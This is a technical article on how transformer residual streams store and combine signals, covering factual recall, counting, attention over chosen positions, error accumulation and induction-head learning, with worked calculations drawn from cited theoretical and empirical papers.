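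Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, measured how much width this saves. Their task has 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Each relation randomly matches the subjects one to one with the same set of 4,096 attributes. Given a subject and a relation, the model must predict the attribute. With 16 relations, it must memorize 65,536 facts, with no pattern to make this easier. The model has one layer, with attention that weights all tokens equally, followed by an MLP. They trained it at six widths from 32 to 768, both with trainable embeddings and with the input embeddings of subjects and attributes frozen, using three random seeds for each setting.

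The model memorized everything at widths of 128 and above when its embeddings were learned, for every number of relations, but needed a width of at least 512 for 16 relations when they were frozen. The model with frozen embeddings could still train its output projection, so the fourfold difference comes from the input embeddings.

The gap widens as the number of subjects grows. In a second experiment with eight relations, Ravfogel and colleagues varied N from 128 to 32,768 and searched for the smallest width that gave 95% accuracy.

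| Embeddings | MLP hidden width | How the minimum stream width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 64, or 4d | as a + b log₂ N |
| Frozen | 64 | roughly as N |
| Frozen | 4d | roughly as √N |

The two results for frozen embeddings follow from counting parameters. The number of facts is proportional to N, and the weights have to store them all. If the MLP has 64 hidden neurons, its parameter count is proportional to d, so d must grow like N. If it has 4d hidden neurons, its parameter count is proportional to d², so d only has to grow like √N. With learned embeddings, doubling the number of subjects increases the required width by a fixed number of coordinates.

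A frozen random embedding only identifies its subject, but a learned one can also store the subject's facts, so it needs less width. Each new subject adds d trainable numbers to the embedding table, so this storage grows with the number of subjects. With 16 relations and 4,096 attributes, the facts about one subject take 16 × 12 = 192 bits, or 1.5 bits per coordinate at width 128. With R relations and N attributes, they take R log₂ N bits, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a width of order R log N is enough.

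In their construction, a subject's embedding consists of R blocks, and each block contains a short code for the subject's attribute under one relation. The MLP uses the relation to select the matching block. It doesn't have to store any facts, so it can stay small. The construction still relies on near-orthogonality, but now among the attribute codes within a block, which need only about log N coordinates each. Trained models pack the codes more tightly. For 16 relations, they needed 128 coordinates, while the proof requires 6R log N + 1, which is at least 799.

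Several tests suggest that trained models work this way. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map for each relation and could read the correct attribute from a learned subject embedding almost perfectly. The same method did no better than chance on frozen embeddings. They then froze a trained MLP, invented new random facts, and used the fitted maps to calculate subject embeddings that encode them. The MLP answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it must have learned to select an attribute rather than store particular ones.

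The errors of overly narrow models also fit this explanation. With learned embeddings, 16 relations and widths of 24 to 48, between 78% and 84% of the wrong answers were correct for the same subject under a different relation. With random guessing, the share would be 0.37%. These models had retrieved the subject's attributes but could not separate them. In frozen models with similar accuracy, the share was 39%.

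Ravfogel and colleagues note that their construction, despite its smaller width, has a similar total number of parameters to earlier ones, because it moves storage from the MLP to the embedding table. At width 128, the table of subjects has 524,288 entries, eight for each fact. Moving the storage benefits a transformer because looking up an embedding requires much less computation than multiplying by a large matrix.

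The advantage shrinks for questions that chain several facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". If the model has to answer in a single pass, a subject's embedding must encode all the answers reachable in k steps, and the width in the construction grows as Rᵏ log N. With 16 relations and two steps, each subject has 256 such answers. Alternatively, an MLP with a width of order N × R can store the facts, which lets the stream shrink to a width of order k + log N + log R. If the model can write each intermediate answer as a token, it can look up that token's embedding for the next step, and a width of order R log N + k is enough for any number of steps k.

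## Where does the approximation break down?

A lookup tolerates interference because the right candidate only has to score higher than the others. Many other computations can fail at widths where lookups work well, because they need an exact amount, depend on two signals together, or reuse a result many layers later.

### Counting

Suppose a head attends equally to all T positions of a sequence, and the tokens have frozen random embeddings of length 1. The head's output is the average of these embeddings. If token a occurs c times, its read-out is c/T plus interference, so one more occurrence adds 1/T. If the other tokens are all different, their overlaps with a add up to an error of about 1/√(Td). Measured in occurrences, this is

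error ≈ √(T/d).

For T = 1,024 and d = 128, one occurrence adds 0.00098 to the read-out, while the interference is about 0.0028, equivalent to 2.8 occurrences. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give the right count only 14% of the time. This rises to 38% at d = T and reaches 95% at about d = 16T, or 16,384. One-hot vectors give exact proportions at any length with one coordinate per vocabulary item. For a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, random embeddings would therefore need about 16 times the width of one-hot vectors to reach 95% accuracy.

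Repeated tokens make the error worse, because every copy has the same overlap with a. If a single other token fills 1,000 positions, the typical error at width 128 is 88 occurrences. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, use repetition to prove that no choice of embeddings avoids the problem. If the vocabulary has at least 2d tokens, the Welch bound guarantees that some pair overlaps by at least 1/√(2d − 1). A sequence made up half of one and half of the other gives an error of at least T/(2√(2d − 1)), which is 32 occurrences in the example. (The theorem gives the error as order √T because its proof sets T = d. At a fixed width, the error grows in proportion to T.)

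Averaging also loses the length of the sequence. Writing a sequence twice doubles every token's count but leaves the average unchanged, so even a model with one-hot tokens needs positional information to count.

Yehudai and colleagues describe a construction that counts with a width of only about log N for N tokens.

1. The last token attends only to copies of itself. If there are c copies, each gets 1/c of the attention.
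2. The last position carries a marker that no other position has, so the head's output contains the marker with strength 1/c.
3. An MLP converts 1/c into c.

The first step requires large scores. If J is the largest overlap between two tokens, the factor β on the scores must be at least ln(2T)/(1 − J). For T = 1,024, this is 7.6 with orthogonal tokens and about 13 with 1,024 random tokens at width 128. The last step is more demanding, because the construction uses four neurons for each possible count, or 4,096 for sequences of 1,024 tokens. An MLP with one hidden layer cannot do much better, because its output is piecewise linear and approximating 1/x takes a new piece every few counts.

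Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, avoid this problem by giving the model a separate output score for each possible count. Their one-layer models had to count how often each token occurred in a sequence of 10 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 32. With separate scores, one hidden neuron can be enough, because the output layer can make a different score the highest in each interval of the neuron's value.

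A transformer can use inventory-based or relation-based counting. In inventory-based counting, the MLP has a neuron for every token in the alphabet and reads the counts from a mixture of the whole sequence. In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens and the MLP only has to measure the total. If attention averages the sequence, an exact inventory requires all overlaps between embeddings to stay below 1/(2T − 3), which is 1/17 here. Even vectors that meet the Welch bound would need 29 of the 32 coordinates.

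An inventory tolerates much more overlap between embeddings when the attention layer compares tokens. Each overlap is then squared, because it enters both the attention score and the MLP's comparison, so an overlap of 0.3 causes an error of only 0.09. Overlaps may now be as large as 1/√(T − 1), or 1/3. The paper gives the resulting width as 7, but its formula gives 7.2, which rounds up to 8. Behrens and colleagues found suitable vectors at width 12. For 1,024 positions and GPT-2's vocabulary, the same formulas give about 49,660 coordinates for plain averaging and 1,003 when attention compares tokens. This method still needs one MLP neuron per vocabulary item.

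A steep softmax can suppress mismatched tokens almost completely, which reduces the required width to about log₂ N. With unlimited numerical precision, four coordinates would be enough for any alphabet, but training did not produce this solution in any of the models. When the width was smaller than the alphabet, models with frozen random embeddings counted less accurately than models with learned embeddings.

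Yehudai and colleagues also trained small transformers with widths of 16 to 64. The error rose as the vocabulary outgrew the width, until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Extra layers and heads delayed this but did not prevent it. The abstract describes a strict drop where vocabulary size equals width, while the results section describes a steady decline. Four pretrained language models also miscounted on tasks with vocabularies of at most eight tokens. Any of these models has room for eight orthogonal embeddings, so a lack of room can't explain those errors.

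Larger weights can compensate for crowded embeddings. For a transformer of any depth, Yehudai and colleagues prove that the error on some sequence is at least

T/2 − KR / (N^(1/d) − 1),

where K limits how much the network can amplify a difference between two inputs and R is the greatest length of an embedding. (Their commentary has N^(1/d) approaching 1 as N grows, but it increases.) With GPT-2's vocabulary and width and T = 1,024, this comes to about 512 − 70KR, so the bound rules out only models with KR below about 7.

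Finding how often the most frequent token occurs is harder because any token could be the most frequent. For a one-layer model with h heads of width d and p bits per number, the product dhp must be at least of order min(N, T), however large the MLP is. The proof puts one set of tokens in the first half of a sequence and another set in the second half. Some token occurs twice only if the sets overlap, and deciding whether they do requires a known minimum amount of communication between the halves. GPT-2's 12 heads of 64 coordinates hold 12,288 bits at 16-bit precision, so it easily meets this bound for 1,024 tokens.

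In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers can test any combination of polynomial inequalities between token counts. This does not contradict the limits above because, as Yehudai and colleagues point out, such results do not cover the case where the vocabulary outgrows the width.

### Averaging a chosen group of positions

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study a task in which every position holds a data vector and a list of q positions. The output at each position is the average of the q data vectors on its list. They prove that one attention head can approximate these averages if and only if its queries and keys have at least about q coordinates, up to factors that depend on numerical precision.

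The size of the attention model grows only logarithmically with sequence length. A recurrent network needs memory proportional to the length, and a fully connected network needs a first layer about as wide as the whole input. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) extends the result on fully connected networks from worst-case inputs to the expected error on random inputs.

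With random embeddings, a simple query for attending to q listed positions is the sum of their keys. Listed positions then score about 1 on average. In a head with 64 coordinates and 1,024 positions, the highest score among unlisted positions is about √(2q ln 1,024 / 64). This is 0.81 for q = 3 and exceeds 1 for q = 5, so the method works for at most three or four positions.

The listed positions also get unequal weights. For q = 3, two listed scores typically differ by about 0.18, so scaling the scores by β = 10 gives one position about six times the attention of the other. An accurate average needs a query designed for the whole group. Sanford and colleagues construct such a query for every possible group, and they note that an earlier method based on random projections scales less well with q.

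Several heads can also divide a large group among themselves and add their results, at the cost of one head per part.

### Narrow heads

If a GPT-2 head used a random projection to reduce the stream to the head's 64 query and key coordinates, the typical overlap between embeddings would rise from 0.036 to 0.125. For a query that should match one signal among 1,024 keys, each containing 26 unit signals, typical interference would rise from 0.18 to 0.64. The largest wrong score would rise from 0.69 to about 2.4, which is higher than the right key's score of about 1.

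A trained head can avoid most of this noise if it has learned which 64 dimensions to keep. Suppose all positional embeddings lie in those dimensions. The projection leaves them unchanged, while an unrelated random signal keeps only one twelfth of its squared length. The signal's inner product with a positional embedding stays at about 1/√768, so 25 unrelated signals add interference of only 0.18. Other positions still overlap with the right one by about 0.125, and the worst of the 1,023 by about 0.4, so the right position still scores highest in most cases.

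If a head's signals have a subspace of their own, the positional embeddings can no longer spread over the whole stream. This is a partial return to separate blocks. Most heads also have to share a subspace, because a width of 768 has room for only 12 mutually orthogonal subspaces of 64 dimensions, and GPT-2 has 144 heads.

### Combinations of signals

Bietti and colleagues pointed out that a linear memory must map a sum of two signals to the sum of their separate outputs, which sometimes makes it impossible to rank the answers correctly. For example, Ireland drives on the left and is not a monarchy, while Spain drives on the right and is a monarchy. If the stream holds one embedding for the country and one for the question, a linear memory cannot rank "yes" and "no" correctly for both countries on both "Does it drive on the left?" and "Is it a monarchy?"

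| | Drives on the left? | Monarchy? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | yes | no |
| Spain | no | yes |

With a linear memory, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" in each cell is the sum of a country term and a question term. The two "yes" cells together contain both countries and both questions, and so do the two "no" cells, so the two pairs have equal totals. Correct answers require a positive total for the "yes" cells and a negative total for the "no" cells, which is impossible at any width. A concatenated stream has the same problem if it feeds a linear layer.

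An MLP neuron can detect "Ireland" and "drives on the left" together by adding their read-outs. Without interference, the sum is 2 if both signals are present, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. With a threshold of 3/2, the neuron responds only to the pair, as long as the interference stays below 1/2. When the stream holds k signals, the interference in the sum of two read-outs is typically about √(2k/d). For 26 signals at width 768 this is 0.26, so a neuron with exactly one of its two signals present responds by mistake about 3% of the time.

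*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the width at which a whole layer of such neurons is correct. In its model, k of m possible signals are present and the layer has a neuron for every pair. Let λ₁ be the level that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability 1/k, and λ₀ the level it exceeds with probability 1/(m − k). For k = 26 and m = 50,257, these are 1.77 and 4.11. The formulas are exact only in the limit of large k, so the widths in the table are rough.

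| Task | Width | For k = 26, m = 50,257 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize every single signal | k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 900 |
| Recognize every pair, best threshold | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2,300 |
| Recognize every pair, threshold 3/2 | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 3,600 |

The best threshold is somewhat above 3/2 because absent signals far outnumber present ones, so their largest error is more extreme. Pairs need more width than single signals because the readings of the two weakest present signals must add up to more than those of the strongest present signal and the strongest absent one.

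Recognizing the single signals first and combining them afterwards would reduce the width from 2,300 to 900, but it would require an extra layer and a neuron for each of the 50,257 signals. Either way, an MLP can recognize only a small selection of combinations, because there are 1.26 billion pairs and a GPT-2 layer has 3,072 neurons.

The widths in the table are for codes that add random vectors. Li and colleagues also describe a code that needs only about 2k coordinates. It assigns each signal a number and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that is zero at the numbers of the signals present and positive at the numbers of all others. A neuron can check for two signals at once by adding the polynomial's values at their numbers, because the sum is zero only if both are present. However, for 26 signals from GPT-2's vocabulary, the coefficients can reach about 10²⁴⁴, which is far too large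 for a neural network to use.

### Errors that accumulate over depth

Layers write their errors back into the stream, where later layers read them as part of the input, so the errors can grow. Suppose a signal passes through a chain of associative memories, each storing 65 pairs of random unit vectors of width 128 as a plain sum, with each memory's output vectors serving as the next one's input vectors. The first memory returns the right output plus small amounts of the 64 wrong ones. The next memory stores pairs for those wrong vectors too, so it carries the errors forward and adds new interference.

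On average, each comparison with the stored vectors multiplies the total squared strength of all the components by

1 + (M − 1)/d = 1 + 64/128 = 1.5,

where M is the number of pairs. The right output keeps an average strength of 1, so all the growth is error. Reading the result requires one more comparison, which gives the following estimates.

| Memories passed | Typical wrong read-out | Largest of 64 wrong read-outs |
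|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 1.8 |

Read-out is reliable with one memory, doubtful with four and useless with eight. Wrong read-outs grow much more slowly in a wider stream. At width 768, the growth factor is 1.08, and the typical wrong read-out after eight memories is only 0.13.

Attention removes some errors. If the right key scores far above the others, the softmax gives it nearly all the weight, and small errors in the scores have little effect. Errors in the copied vector remain, because the value and output matrices are linear.

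Thresholds can stop noise from accumulating across layers. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers networks whose intermediate results are all 0 or 1. If every intended 1 comes out as at least 3/4 and every intended 0 as at most 1/4, a threshold restores the exact values before the next layer, so noise no longer limits depth. In the chain above, the largest wrong read-out after one memory is about 0.33, which exceeds the 1/4 limit, so the stream would have to be somewhat wider.

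*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) also uses an error-correction step. Its analysis assumes that fewer than d^(1/3) features are active, or at most nine at width 768. Under this assumption, the interference from features that share neurons is of order √(s/d) for s active features, up to logarithmic factors, which is about the same as in a single plain read-out.

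Thresholds clean up the signals but do not limit how many there are. If 26 signals are present and a layer writes an output for every pair, it adds 325 more, and the interference at width 768 rises from 0.18 to 0.68. Li and colleagues prove that a width of order K log Q is sufficient for a circuit with random vectors that writes each active output once. K is the largest number of signals the stream holds at any read, and Q is the total number of read-outs. Depth has little effect on this bound if layers write few signals, but a circuit that keeps combining every signal with every other needs an extremely wide stream.

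### Errors that point the same way

The estimate √(k/d) holds only if the overlaps partly cancel. For 26 signals at width 768, it gives 0.18, but 26 overlaps of the typical size, 0.036, would add up to 0.94 if they all had the same sign, which is almost as much as a signal that is present. Embeddings can therefore be nearly orthogonal in every pair and still interfere strongly when summed.

An average overlap of only 1/√(kd), or 0.007, makes the shared error as large as the random error. Measurements are needed to determine whether the embeddings of language models share directions in this way.

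The harm from a shared direction depends on which candidates share it. If all embeddings contain the same component, it raises every read-out by about the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. A fixed threshold would fail, but subtracting the average embedding fixes this, leaving one fewer dimension.

A component that only related tokens share is more harmful. In a text about cooking, ten food words might each overlap by 0.15 with a food word that does not occur. The absent word's read-out would then be 1.5, higher than that of an unrelated word that does occur.

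A model can correct for this by testing only the part of each embedding that is orthogonal to the shared direction. If the related words overlap by ρ, this part has length √(1 − ρ), so interference from unrelated signals grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). The factor is 1.08 for ρ = 0.15 but 3.2 for ρ = 0.9. This correction also requires knowing the shared direction of each group.

As with plain read-outs, the width must be of order k² log m for the results to be correct on every possible set of k signals. Li and colleagues prove this for neurons that detect pairs with a threshold of 3/2, provided that log k is small compared with log m. If the width is a sufficiently small multiple of k² log m, some set almost certainly causes an error.

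Errors in different neurons can also be correlated, because all the neurons read the same vector. If one absent signal has a large read-out, it can trigger every neuron that pairs it with a present signal, so errors come in rare but large bursts. In one simulated setting with 1,024 active signals, none of the 4,096 random trials had an error, although the expected number of errors per trial was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. A layer can therefore be almost always right even when its average error count is huge, and keeping the average low can require up to twice the width.

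Training can also align signals that a random matrix would keep nearly orthogonal. The induction head relies on the first head's matrix W₁ to give a fetched token a new direction. If training changed W₁ so that e_a and W₁e_a overlapped by 0.5, the second head would give a score of 0.5 to the earlier position of a and a score of 1 to the position after it. This would halve the correct position's lead, and widening the stream would not restore it.

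## Do results proved for separated signals hold in trained transformers that add them?

Many theorems about how attention learns are proved for models in which signals cannot interfere, but real transformers add their signals. Whether such a theorem holds in real transformers depends on which overlaps between signals its proof omits and on how trained additive models behave.

### What the proofs leave out

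When signals are added, a token's vector can overlap with those of other tokens, positions and attention head outputs. Concatenation puts tokens, positions and head outputs in separate blocks, which removes the overlaps between blocks. Vectors within the same block, such as those of two tokens, can still overlap unless the proof also assumes orthogonal embeddings.

| Analysis | Stream | Embeddings | Overlaps removed |
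|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | Concatenated | One-hot | All |
| Varre and colleagues | Concatenated | Orthogonal | All |
| Muşat and colleagues, 19 dimensions | Concatenated | Any distribution unchanged by rotation | Between blocks only |
| Muşat and colleagues, training time | Concatenated | Orthonormal | All |
| Wang and Sato | Additive | Inner products set to 0 | All |
| Bietti and colleagues, gradient steps | Additive | Random Gaussian | All, in the limit of large width |

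A proof that removes all overlaps between signals cannot show how wide a stream must be. For example, Nichani and colleagues bound how far their trained model's loss is above the minimum. The bound depends on the sequence length, the alphabet size and a constant that describes the data, but not on any width.

The width also disappears when Muşat and colleagues calculate how long an induction head takes to form. Their sequences contain N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and the model must output its label. All vectors have D coordinates. With orthonormal inputs, the loss depends only on N and three weights: α in the first attention layer, β in the second and γ in the output layer. It equals

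γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)² − 2γs/(s + 2N − 1) + 1,

where s = exp(β e^α/(e^α + 2N − 2)). D does not appear, so the formula gives the same training time for every stream that can hold the orthonormal vectors, which requires D ≥ 2N. To justify the assumption, the paper suggests either preprocessing the inputs or drawing random Gaussian vectors and letting D go to infinity. (It gives the Gaussian variance as 1/√D, but vectors of length 1 need a variance of 1/D.)

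Varre and colleagues study why training often stalls for long periods. Their model learns to predict the next token from the last few tokens, and in experiments its loss stalls at the levels that predictors using fewer tokens would reach. They prove that the gradient at such predictors approaches zero as the sequence length and the weights go to infinity. Their argument depends on exact ties, which separate blocks provide: all positions with the same recent history get exactly the same attention score, so the softmax averages over them. In an additive stream, interference would break the ties, and infinite weights would then give one position all the attention.

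Wang and Sato keep the additive stream but call their first assumption "near-orthogonality" and then state it as uᵢᵀuⱼ = 0. Independent Gaussian vectors almost never satisfy this exactly. The difference matters for one of their results, which predicts how the induction head chooses between two continuations of the same token q. If v₁ follows q at position t₁ and v₂ follows it at a later position t₂, the second head's scores for the two positions are

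e/(t₁ + e − 1) and (1 + e)/(t₂ + e − 1).

For t₁ = 100 and t₂ = 120, the scores are 0.0267 and 0.0305, so v₂ leads by 0.004. With random embeddings at width 768, v₁ and v₂ would each overlap by about 0.036 with the vector that the second head matches against. These overlaps would typically change the difference between the scores by 0.05, about 13 times the predicted lead. Reducing that change to the size of the lead would require a width of about 136,000. In an additive stream of ordinary width, chance overlaps could determine which continuation scores higher, unless training corrects them.

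### An induction head in a stream a tenth as wide

The experiments of Bietti and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because their model's residual stream is far too narrow to keep all signals orthogonal. They generated sequences of 256 characters from an alphabet of 65, using the character frequencies of a small Shakespeare corpus. In each sequence, a few trigger characters are always followed by an output character chosen for that sequence alone. The model can predict this character only by looking back at what followed the trigger earlier.

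The model has 65 token embeddings and 256 positional embeddings, a total of 321 vectors in 128 dimensions. With two layers of one head each, a concatenated stream would need 4 × 321 = 1,284 coordinates, about ten times the model's width. The embeddings stayed at their random initial values, so training could not move them apart.

When Bietti and colleagues trained only the three matrices of the induction head, the model still reached near-perfect accuracy on the characters after repeated triggers. Some interference must have remained, because the stream's width of 128 limits the position-position scores to rank 128. If the first head gave each position's predecessor a score of 1 and all other visible positions a score of 0, those scores would form a triangular table of rank 255. The right key must therefore outscore wrong keys whose scores cannot all be zero.

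A recall probe tested whether the matrices had learned the expected pairs. For a matrix W that should map each input embedding uᵢ to an output embedding vⱼ, the probe counts how often vⱼ has the largest inner product with Wuᵢ among all candidates. All three matrices learned to recall their pairs, although the first attention matrix learned early positions much faster than late ones. After training, the expected pairs also dominated the full table of scores for each matrix.

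The probe tests one embedding at a time, so it measures interference from other stored pairs but not from other signals in the stream. Both kinds of interference affect the model's accuracy, but the model can be accurate without distinguishing all 321 embeddings. As Bietti and colleagues point out, the first head probably only needs to work at the first appearance of each trigger, which is usually early in the sequence. Stored pairs were weaker for late positions in the first attention matrix and for rare triggers, such as capital letters, in the second. The experiment therefore shows that a narrow additive stream can support an induction head, but not how many of the 1,284 possible signals it could use reliably.

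When the model also had to predict ordinary characters, Bietti and colleagues added a linear layer that reads the stream after the second head. Late in training, recall of the expected pairs declined slightly in both this layer and the output matrix. They suggest that the linear layer had begun to use the induction head's output as well as the current token. In a concatenated model, this new use would show up as a separate block of weights, but in the additive model it appears only as a poorer match with the expected pairs.

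A more realistic model, with learned embeddings, a nonlinear MLP and layer normalization, followed a similar course to the simplified model in loss, accuracy and recall during training. The probes used the current embeddings at each step, so they show that the matrices still stored the same associations. They do not measure whether the learned embeddings remained nearly orthogonal.

Normalization could also change how strongly a matrix stores each pair. Bietti and colleagues derive the gradient for a memory whose output is scaled to length 1. The scaling removes the part of each update that points in the direction of the current output, so further examples barely strengthen a pair that is already stored well. This should keep frequent pairs from growing much stronger than rare ones. The scaling removes little at the start of training, when the memory's output is nearly orthogonal to every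 output embedding.

With four heads per layer, the roles became less distinct. One head in the first layer was mostly responsible for finding the previous token, but several heads in the second layer shared the induction step. A theorem about a model with one head per layer can therefore describe a larger model's computation without identifying which heads carry it out.

### The same blocks in a very wide stream

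Muşat and colleagues found the blocks of a disentangled transformer in an additive transformer whose residual stream was much wider than its task required, with 2,048 dimensions for 32 tokens and 32 positions. The four groups of signals that the two heads can produce span at most 256 dimensions, so seven eighths of the stream could have gone unused.

The table compares this model with the other two experiments. The last column uses the earlier estimate for a plain sum of outer products with random embeddings, where the right key scores about 1.

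| Experiment | Possible signals | Width | Coordinates per possible signal | Typical wrong-key score in the second head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, concatenated | 120 | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Muşat and colleagues, additive | 256 | 2,048 | 8 | 0.06 |
| Bietti and colleagues, additive | 1,284 | 128 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

At width 2,048, the signals interfere so little that an additive model should behave much like a concatenated one. The matching blocks confirm this for a trained model with learned embeddings, but they are not evidence about streams with fewer coordinates than signals, such as those of language models.

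The agreement also depends on the task. The additive model had no MLPs or normalization and trained for only 300 steps of 512 sequences each. Its input was eight item-label pairs and a query at a random place in a block of 32 positions. Nichani and colleagues trained their concatenated model for 131,072 steps on sequences with random transition rules, and found the same three-block structure for several maps from positions to earlier positions. When a token depended on several earlier ones, each head in the first layer learned to fetch one of them. The block pattern therefore appears in more than one task, but the experiments with many maps and heads used only the concatenated stream.

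Muşat and colleagues remark that their concatenated stream is equivalent to a very wide additive one. This is reasonable for signals in different blocks. For a fixed list of signals, the Gram matrix G of random embeddings approaches the identity as the width grows, so the sum becomes more like the concatenation. For 256 signals, however, the width must reach about 107,000 before every eigenvalue of G is within 10% of 1. At width 2,048, the eigenvalues would range from about 0.42 to 1.83.

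The remark applies less well within a block. In several experiments with the concatenated model, the items are random Gaussian vectors with 16 or 32 coordinates. Two such vectors typically overlap by 0.25 or 0.18 of their squared length, respectively, compared with 0.02 for random vectors in the additive model. Items in the same block can therefore still interfere with each other, even though concatenation keeps them from interfering with positions.

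The theorem about 19 dimensions allows for this because it doesn't require the items to be orthogonal. Of the 19 numbers, three describe the first attention matrix, 12 the second and four the output matrix. Three of the 19 numbers make up the induction head, and these can develop without the others. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 at zero, the loss fell in much the same way, and slightly sooner.

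### Why equivalent models can train differently

The equivalence theorem guarantees that an additive model has a concatenated counterpart that computes the same function, but it doesn't guarantee that both models will learn the same function, or learn at the same speed, under gradient descent. A difference appears after one gradient step on a single attention matrix.

Let A be the attention matrix of an additive model with frozen embeddings, and let the columns of Z be the vectors of its possible signals. The loss depends on A only through the table of scores between signals,

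B = ZᵀAZ.

1. Let D_B be the gradient of the loss with respect to the entries of B. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to A is Z D_B Zᵀ.
2. A step of size η changes A by −η Z D_B Zᵀ.
3. Multiplying by Zᵀ on the left and Z on the right shows that B changes by −η G D_B G, where G = ZᵀZ.

A concatenated model trains B directly, so the same step changes it by −η D_B. The two updates are equal for every gradient if G is the identity. Otherwise, the additive model learns some combinations of signals faster than others. If λ and μ are the eigenvalues of G for two directions, the additive step in that pair of directions is λμ times the concatenated one.

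G can behave differently from the identity even when the overlaps between pairs of vectors are small. For M random unit vectors in d dimensions, the non-zero eigenvalues of G lie roughly between (1 − √(M/d))² and (1 + √(M/d))², and if M is larger than d, the other M − d are zero. These formulas give the following values for the input embeddings of the two additive models at the start of training.

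| Model | M | d | Non-zero eigenvalues of G | Zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | 64 | 2,048 | 0.68 to 1.38 | 0 |
| Bietti and colleagues | 321 | 128 | 0.34 to 6.7 | 193 |

At width 2,048, the factor λμ stays between about 0.5 and 1.9. At width 128, it is sometimes 45, sometimes 0.1, and exactly zero for combinations of signals that cancel in the sum. Changing the learning rate cannot compensate for these differences because it scales every direction by the same amount.

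A width experiment by Bietti and colleagues fits this calculation. They trained only the induction head's output matrix at several widths and found that it learned the pairs faster in wider streams. With a tuned learning rate, a width of 128 was enough for fast learning within a few iterations. They suggest that greater width makes the problem better conditioned, meaning that the loss curves more evenly across directions. For 65 random token embeddings, the largest eigenvalue of G is about 36 times the smallest at width 128 and 9 times at width 256. The experiment does not show how the whole induction head depends on width, because it left out the two attention matrices.

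They also tested how much a single gradient step can learn about the output matrix from limited data. A handful of batches of 8,192 characters each were enough to recover many of the right outputs, and greater width made this easier.

Real additive models differ from their counterparts in more than G. Their embeddings and value matrices usually change during training, so Z changes along with B. They also split each attention matrix into a query matrix and a key matrix. If both start at zero, neither ever changes, because the gradient of each contains the other as a factor. The concatenated model of Muşat and colleagues uses a single attention matrix, so it learns even though all its weights start at zero. Their proof therefore assumes starting weights from which an ordinary transformer could not learn to attend.

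The symmetry argument behind the 19 dimensions also depends on items and positions occupying separate blocks. The proof rotates all items and labels, leaves the positions unchanged, and shows that the average gradient must keep its form. In a concatenated stream, a block matrix performs this rotation. If an item a and a position p are arbitrary vectors in the same coordinates, no matrix can turn every sum a + p into a rotated a plus an unchanged p. The result could still hold approximately in an additive stream, but it would need a different proof.

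### The order in which the parts are learned

Training builds an induction head in the same order in both streams, starting with the output matrix, followed by the second attention layer and then the first.

For the concatenated stream, Muşat and colleagues prove this order under the assumptions that give the loss formula above, with the correct pair always last and only α, β and γ free to change, all starting at zero. The untrained heads return averages that contain some of the correct label, so γ can grow at once. The gradient of β is proportional to γ, and the gradient of α is roughly β times that of β, so γ must grow before β can, and β before α. They count a weight as learned when it reaches 1/2. For large N, their equations give approximate learning times of 0.7N for γ, N² for β and 1.7N² for α. Simulations with orthonormal inputs and D = 256 confirmed that the total time grows with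 the square of the number of pairs.

Bietti and colleagues tested the order in which matrices learn in the additive stream by freezing different ones for the first 300 iterations. The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its pairs because, as in the concatenated model, fetching the right token does not lower the loss until the output matrix can use it. The second attention matrix could learn more easily with the first frozen than the first could with the second frozen, though training them together worked better still.

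Nichani and colleagues prove their result for the opposite order, but their training algorithm imposes that order. It trains the first attention block and then the second. It fixes the output block at the identity and starts the second attention block as a small multiple of the identity, so the first block has a useful gradient when it starts to learn.

The proofs also assume different kinds of data. Nichani and colleagues note that the derivation by Bietti and colleagues needs an alphabet much larger than the sequence length, while their own needs sequences much longer than the alphabet. Bietti and colleagues wrote their derivation for the additive model, but in the Shakespeare experiment that model learned on sequences four times as long as its alphabet, which is outside the derivation's range. The theories therefore agree on the general mechanism but don't describe the same setting.

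### From a possible solution to a learned one

A proof that a transformer can represent a solution is often only the starting point for an experiment. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) reports experiments in which models were trained on short fragments of a chain of values and tested on the whole chain. Yin and Wang prove that a two-layer transformer can run a program that solves the task, but note that the proof shows only that suitable weights exist.

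Researchers tested trained models by changing one earlier value in the input and trying to read the new value from the model's internal state with a linear map. In models with three layers of three heads each, this worked 74% to 84% of the time for the value needed next, and 2% to 12% of the time for other values. The models had therefore learned to select the relevant signal, as the program requires. The test does not show that the models' weights match those in the proof.

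For separated and added signals, the corresponding experiment would train both kinds of stream on the same task and compare them as the additive stream becomes narrower. None of the induction-head studies does this. Bietti and colleagues trained additive models, and the block pattern that Nichani and colleagues report comes from concatenated ones. Muşat and colleagues trained both, but on different versions of the task and with different training methods:

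| | Additive model | Concatenated model |
|---|---|---|
| Items and labels | 32 fixed tokens | New Gaussian vectors in each sequence |
| Final stream width | 2,048 | 128 or 256 in the runs with D = 16 or 32 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent |

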